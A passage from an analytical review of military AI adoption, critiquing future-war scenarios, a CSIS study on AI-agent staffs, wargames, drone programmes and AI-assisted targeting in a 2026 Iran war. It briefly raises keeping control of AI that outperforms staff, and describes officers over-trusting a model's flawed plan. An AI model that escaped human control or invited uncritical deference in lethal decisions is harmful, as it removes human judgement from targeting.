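British radar is the model, and the chairman's science adviser has written a report on the parallel. She follows it with a summer study, which recommends letting strategic needs guide the development of technology while putting some money into promising inventions with no clear use. It also recommends giving officers ways to promote ideas outside their own service. She finds some comfort in the British case, because fighter pilots in 1938 could not have known what part they would soon play.

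In the story, the threat of attack arrives together with openness and new ideas, so it can't be used to test the book's explanation of innovation against the main rival explanation, fear of attack. It is also unclear how much AI contributes to the good outcome. The rouble collapses, and advances in energy efficiency weaken Russian blackmail. Both would have hurt Moscow without any military reform. The result is also mixed for NATO, because Russia comes to rely more heavily on nuclear threats.

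### Signs of change and the question of likelihood

The commentaries tell readers what to look for if they want to know whether real change is under way:

- entirely new formations, preferably ones that began as published proposals and then became field experiments;
- new arrangements for command and control;
- concepts that force the services to rewrite core doctrine, such as the Army's Field Manual 3-0, *Operations*, and Marine Corps Doctrinal Publication 1, *Warfighting*;
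- agreement among the services on CJADC2, the effort to connect all their sensors and weapons, in place of a separate solution for each.

Jensen and colleagues also describe the opposite sign, a stream of glossy think-tank reports and LinkedIn posts about new code in old bureaucracies. They say readers who see these should expect slow and uneven change.

No single item on the list is enough. New formations appear in "Wild Goose Chases", where they achieve nothing lasting, so a new unit shows mainly that the bureaucracy has loosened. A rewritten manual shows that ideas have moved, but this could also happen in "Fragmented Development". Bayes' theorem, which the chairman in that story keeps trying to explain to her fellow officers, makes the point more exactly:

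P(future | sign) ∝ P(sign | future) × P(future)

Suppose an analyst gives each future a 25 percent chance and guesses how probable each sign would be in each future, as shown below. The last two columns assume that the two signs are independent within each future.

| Future | Chance of new formations | Chance of a rewritten manual | Probability after new formations | Probability after both signs |
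|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise Fulfilled | 90% | 80% | 47% | 80% |
| Fragmented Development | 20% | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| Wild Goose Chases | 70% | 10% | 37% | 8% |
| Stagnation | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

With these invented numbers, new formations nearly double the probability of success but also make a wild goose chase much more likely, and the manual makes the difference between those two outcomes.

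The signs also need more precise wording. The Army issued new editions of Field Manual 3-0 in 2008, 2017 and 2022, so another edition would mean little by itself. The Marine Corps has kept the same basic text of *Warfighting* since 1997, so replacing it would mean much more. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of the research organisation RAND, with Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus, propose that analysts break each scenario into drivers and signals, turn the signals into questions with definite answers, and track forecasters' probabilities over time. One such question might be whether the Marine Corps will replace *Warfighting* before 2030 with a text that changes how the Corps assigns decisions to people and machines.

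Jensen and colleagues give almost no probabilities for their scenarios. They call the path in "Wild Goose Chases" "less likely" than the one in "Fragmented Development", without saying why. They give "Stagnation" a "non-zero chance", which could mean 1 percent or 60. This is normal in scenario planning. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) explain that scenario planners believe there are too many possible futures to judge by anything except plausibility, whereas forecasters think they can calculate odds. Tetlock and Scoblic recommend combining the two approaches. A general who has to choose between paying for new units and paying for new doctrine would want to know which failure is more probable.

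### The scenarios as a method

Much of the scenarios' design is conventional. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for officials from Britain's Government Office for Science, recommends building four futures from two uncertainties and adding media headlines and "A Day in the Life of" narratives to bring them to life. It also advises against giving good names to the futures one likes and bad names to the rest. The names "Stagnation", "Wild Goose Chases" and "Promise Fulfilled" plainly go against this advice.

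But the rule is for planners who want to stay neutral between futures, whereas Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo hope their stories will inspire Americans to speed up the work needed for an advantage over China. They describe the method for "Stagnation" as "a premortem of sorts". In *Performing a Project Premortem*, the psychologist Klein (2007) contrasts this method with ordinary criticism, in which a team asks what might go wrong with its plan. In a premortem, the team assumes that the plan has already failed and asks what did go wrong, which makes it easier for people with doubts to speak.

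The evidence for this is encouraging but slight. Klein cites 1989 research in which imagining that an event had already happened made people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for an outcome. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature thin and notes that this is the only research Klein cites. "Stagnation" also leaves out the part of the exercise that draws on a team's private doubts, because three authors have already supplied the reasons for failure. A war college could restore that part by giving officers only the ending and asking them to write the history.

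The four futures in *Information in War* differ in how the military itself behaves, which is unusual. Planners commonly use scenarios to describe conditions they don't control, and then ask how a policy would do in each. For this reason the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves British government policy out of its five futures. A planner can't test a proposed reform against "Stagnation" in this way, because in that future the reform has failed by definition. The advantage is that the scenarios concentrate on things the Pentagon can change. It has little say over how fast AI improves, but it decides who gets promoted and how large a headquarters should be.

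The scenarios' main weakness is that the technology hardly varies among them. The Government Office for Science treats AI capability as a main uncertainty even over four years. Its futures range from systems that outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks to systems that outperform experts at virtually all of them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, likewise arranges five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its development. The recent pace of progress supports this approach. METR, an evaluation group cited by the Government Office for Science, found that leading models could complete software tasks that take people about 4 minutes in March 2024 and about 12 hours in February 2026, succeeding roughly half the time. Yet in all four scenarios for 2040, AI remains an assistant or a weapon, and people decide how much of it to use. If AI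 could do a staff's work better than the staff, the hard problem for a chairman would be keeping control of it.

Where technology does differ between the stories, it makes them harder to compare. Cars in "Promise Fulfilled" drive themselves at almost 100 miles an hour, while automated driving in "Stagnation" is limited to 50. Better military doctrine wouldn't explain that difference. The faster cars may only be background detail, but they make the successful Pentagon look like part of a generally more successful country.

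None of the four futures includes a major war. The closest is NATO's contest with Russian agents, so readers never learn whether the reformed military would win a large battle or whether the old one would lose it. China, the rival that matters most to the authors, appears only in a few headlines. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo say that "Stagnation" would leave the United States far behind the Chinese military, but in that scenario's headline China's AI simulators are struggling in early tests. In "Fragmented Development" the simulators learn American doctrine and decision-making from social media. This complicates the book's call for officers to debate more openly, since an adversary can read the debate too, but the commentary doesn't address the problem.

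In these scenarios, AI itself causes mostly comic or domestic harm. A digital physician gives soldiers bad marriage counselling, and a driverless car hits a kerb while avoiding a pedestrian. The more serious possibility is in "Promise Fulfilled", where NATO's systems automatically send aircraft to meet Russian intrusions. *Algorithms at War*, by the same authors, warned about automation that acts on an alert before anyone has time to doubt it, but here they count it as a success.

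A premortem of that success would imagine a crisis in 2040 that happens even though NATO has the same open institutions, new ideas about war and new formations. A Russian transport aircraft with a navigation fault strays over Estonia, and the system classifies it as a provocation. Uncrewed interceptors reach it within minutes, and one collides with it. Moscow, which now relies on nuclear threats, has to decide whether the collision was deliberate.

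## What the CSIS Futures Lab and the US military have done since 2022

In "Fragmented Development", large headquarters remain in place despite every new algorithm. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) have since argued for replacing such headquarters, and the present staff system, with small groups of officers who supervise AI agents. Their study, *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, came from Jensen's Futures Lab at CSIS.

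American staffs still divide their work much as Napoleon's did, with separate sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and logistics. Jensen and Strohmeyer think this structure is too slow and that China could destroy a large headquarters in its opening strikes. They offer three alternatives, each based on the work of a sociologist.

### Three designs for a staff

The Networked Staff keeps the old sections but makes them smaller and gives each its own AI agent. If a unit expects an attack, a few intelligence officers work with their agent to predict the enemy's moves. The predictions go to the agent for artillery and missiles, which chooses areas to target and checks that there is enough ammunition. Officers review the results before the commander sees them. The design follows Bruno Latour, who saw knowledge as the product of networks that link people and things. The design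 fails if the links between agents break, and sections working separately may reach conflicting conclusions.

The Relational Staff needs the fewest people. It follows Harrison White's work on social networks by grouping agents into clusters. Each cluster covers all the staff functions and can produce a whole plan in seconds. One cluster might plan to wear the attackers down from prepared positions while another plans to strike them first. A human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans. But an inexperienced commander may ask the wrong questions, and China could try to blackmail or kill the few officers trained for this job.

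The Adaptive Staff treats planning, fighting and assessment as one continuous cycle. It follows Andrew Abbott, who stressed how much unexpected events shape organisations. For example, officers ask a planning agent for a defence along a ridge and a river, and the agent drafts one using doctrine and historical cases. Operations agents then test the draft against supplies, unit readiness and the enemy's likely routes, and send back corrections. The plan keeps changing as reports arrive. But agents may wait for updates when the staff needs to act, and commanders may struggle to trace a recommendation's source.

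### How the designs compared

The team collected more than 200 texts on the three sociologists, the history of staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine. It loaded them into Scale AI's Donovan platform so that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could draw on them. The models described what a staff based on each sociologist's ideas would look like, listed its strengths and weaknesses, and assessed it against three Chinese campaigns. The campaigns, which Jensen explains in American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), were a blockade that could starve Taiwan or prepare an invasion, missile salvos against military centres and infrastructure, and a landing across the strait. In winter 2024, about ten experienced officers at each of three workshops discussed the models' output.

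The models also scored the designs, producing 90 scores for each. The averages were:

| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer preferred the Adaptive Staff because it had the highest overall score and they expected its feedback loops to help a force reorganise under attack. They list as a key finding that it came first in every scenario, but the Relational Staff scored highest in the landing scenario. The three Adaptive scores average 4.23, not the reported 4.39, so there is also an arithmetical error somewhere. The Adaptive Staff leads overall with either figure.

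It is less clear what the scores measure. Jensen and Strohmeyer report statistically significant differences between the designs. But the scores came from three models answering the same prompts many times, so this shows only that the models consistently preferred one description to another. The same models had helped write the descriptions. Nobody ran a simulated campaign with any of these staffs, although the study calls the exercise a set of wargames. The models also didn't score the existing staff system, so the scores can't support the study's claim that smaller staffs produce more good options faster than existing ones.

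Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend the Adaptive Staff as the better foundation for operations that demand speed, but they describe their results as "only illustrative" and ask for years of experiments with outside evaluation. They also make a good argument for the Relational Staff, which gives people more room to exercise judgement. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet submarine commanders showed restraint that may have prevented a war, and the early days of a blockade could call for the same kind of judgement.

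The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the study, according to its CSIS summary, Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. Matthew Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare at Scale AI, which sells systems of this kind to the military. Before that he ran the Pentagon office's main series of command experiments, which the study recommends the office extend. The call for more experiments and more computing power deserves some credit on its merits, but it comes from people with an interest in the answer.

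The proposal belongs with "Promise Fulfilled" because it combines new ideas about command with a new organisation, but it has not yet been put into practice. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo warned that think tanks can publish many reports while change remains slow.

### Officers working with AI

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame on 18 July 2025 in which one team of officers at the US Army War College used Donovan with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources, and the team didn't notice for thirty minutes of play. Even then, one player said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

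In another exercise that month, trainee Army strategists wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the scenario hadn't mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason its way to an unprecedented possibility. One exercise is weak evidence for this, especially as the trainees missed Taiwan too.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. Its planning mistakes are therefore weak evidence of what current AI can do. The player's reaction is more worrying, because it could get worse as the software improves. A team that has seen fifty good plans will probably check the next one less carefully.

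Their view of command as a human art resembles the outlook of the officers in "Stagnation", but they aren't trying to stop the experiments. The War College is putting more generative AI into its wargames. The danger they describe is closer to the one in *Algorithms at War*, where a person keeps formal authority but hardly deliberates.

Newer trials gave much better results. In September 2025 a unit from Nellis Air Force Base tested planning tools in downtown Las Vegas with American, British and Canadian operators. Six teams came from industry and one from the unit itself. Their task was to generate courses of action, such as ways for a bomber to reach a target with the refuelling and protection it needs. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's figures:

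| | Time to produce plans | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |

The tools accounted for fuel, time and the mix of aircraft, limits of the kind that the War College plan had ignored. Organisers saw no hallucinations, or invented outputs. However, the comparison sets the best software against typical human performance, and people added the effects of weather by hand. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) adds that the vendor behind the 97 percent had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand, and that the trial was a two-week sprint. One operator called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions".

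Even with these caveats, there was a large improvement in speed, and probably in quality, on a well-prepared problem. That doesn't show how many officers a headquarters needs. Richards and Arrington would shrink the part of a staff that produces information but largely keep the part that coordinates it and is responsible for it, because spare people help a headquarters keep working if it loses a connection or a section chief. They want the Pentagon to choose one headquarters and try alternative designs there, which would be a much better test than asking chatbots for scores.

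The Nellis trials fit the early stages of both "Promise Fulfilled" and "Wild Goose Chases". Outsiders took part and the results were impressive, but air forces already perform the task involved. Daily work in Washington looks more like "Fragmented Development". In August 2026 the Pentagon added a military version of ChatGPT to the AI platform it offers its workforce, yet Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that no one at the Pentagon would be aware of a revolution in office work.

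### Swarms

Jensen's other main interest is drones. In *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* (2023), he called himself a "shameless swarming enthusiast". Cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather troops for an attack, but his latest report, *The Art of Swarming* (2026), argues that drone swarms can restore the offensive if commanders have a clear concept for using them. It explores how American forces could use swarms in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics.

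These scenarios depict fighting, which the four stories about 2040 did not. The demand for a clear concept also follows from the book, where experiments without new ideas lead to "Wild Goose Chases". But in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, finds that swarms in Ukraine remain immature and still need at least one pilot. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published the paper.

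### Replicator and its successors

The Pentagon launched Replicator in August 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small exploding drones that cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause. To avoid creating new bureaucracy, the programme was given no budget line of its own, so its money came through the services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two offices managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. Units received the drones without new doctrine. Replicator is the clearest real example of "Fragmented Development" because it was a new idea that depended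 on old organisations to carry it out.

The Pentagon has since merged many of its buying offices and abolished its slow formal process for defining requirements. It has also fielded one drone quickly. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract to make LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. This is a small example of what "Promise Fulfilled" describes, although the contract came through a programme created in 2022, before the latest reforms.

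### Command networks, doctrine and new formations

Progress on CJADC2, the effort to link all the services, is harder to judge. The Pentagon announced a first working version in February 2024. But *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide investment in CJADC2 or measure its progress. The services also kept their own programmes, including the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, whose team led the Nellis trials. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds. That could bring integration closer, but Steckler warns that reorganising the buying offices won't ensure that Army, Navy and Air Force systems can fight together. For now CJADC2 also resembles "Fragmented Development".

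Core doctrine has changed less than the software. The Army issued a new edition of Field Manual 3-0 in March 2025 but kept multidomain operations, the central concept of the 2022 edition. The Marine Corps has not replaced *Warfighting*.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. Like any new unit, it could fit either "Promise Fulfilled" or "Wild Goose Chases". It could set common standards and develop new ways of fighting, or it could only supply drones to units that fight as before.

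### AI in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran showed how quickly the military can adopt AI when the software fits what it already does. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the two together generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces made about 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

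Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that analysts once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, that image-recognition software raised this to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, so by then the number of targets Maven could process was probably not what limited the bombing.

Steckler judges that the faster strikes brought no strategic success and didn't change how America fights. He compares them with the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of sorties was a poor measure of progress. The campaign therefore resembles "Wild Goose Chases", in which services use AI to perfect the long-range precision strike they already prefer.

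It also shows the gap in the book's table, which doesn't include a military that adopts AI quickly and does harm with it. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, and the US military opened a formal investigation. Steckler doesn't attribute the strike to AI. But a headquarters that can approve hundreds of strikes a day has less time to question each one, whatever software it uses.

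### Are structure and ideas the main obstacles?

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight overlapping groups, using autonomous drones as his main case. The examples below are his, and the last column compares them with the theory in *Information in War*.

| Barrier | Example | Covered by the book's theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object recognition is about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | No |
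| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopter pilots | Yes, as ideas |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed the Switchblade | Yes, as structure |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Only indirectly |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | No |
| Testing and evaluation | The Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% | No |
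| Integration | Units need new training, supplies and control of crowded airspace | Partly |
| Human oversight | In Afghanistan, permission to strike could take up to an hour | No |

Counting the rows would exaggerate the theory's weakness, because some barriers matter more than others. Steckler's best case supports the book. It matches "Wild Goose Chases" almost exactly, because the Army built a new kind of unit around an old idea of how to fight. In 2006 an Army aviation brigade in Iraq paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said that success rates rose from 80 percent to as much as 95. In 2014 the Army put Apaches and Shadow drones under one command, but used the drones mainly as extra eyes for the pilots. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Units began leaving it behind, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025.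 It also named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the idea.

The military would face other obstacles even if its generals changed their minds. Steckler quotes one manufacturer's claim that building drones in the United States is 100 times more expensive because the country limits the use of Chinese components in weapons. The defence budget reached about $1 trillion in 2026, but more money alone won't fix this soon, because new factories and suppliers take time to establish. In 2024, an Army project manager also said the service's data was poorly suited to training AI because it was scattered and unlabelled.

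Testing differs from the other barriers because removing it can slow adoption if operators don't trust the systems. In 2024 a Navy captain fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off an AI software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive many rules on testing, contracts and hiring, and required the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry approve of removing outdated rules but warn that operators will bypass systems whose failures nobody has studied. The Pentagon then missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

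War would remove some barriers faster than others. Ukraine cut the approval time for new drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks. Senior Ukrainian officials resisted small piloted drones until demand from the front overcame their resistance. Like the historical cases, this suggests that fear of defeat can change both ideas and bureaucracies. Steckler expects a major war to have the same effect on the United States, but not to solve every technical and industrial problem in time.

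The answer depends on what the military is trying to adopt. For drones, components, factories and testing matter at least as much as structure and ideas. For staff work, the book's explanation is stronger. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly calls organising the service to use AI the real challenge. The Pentagon already has capable software, classified networks to run some of it on and a large budget. It could set up the test headquarters that Richards and Arrington propose without building factories, but it would have to decide which officers' jobs to change.
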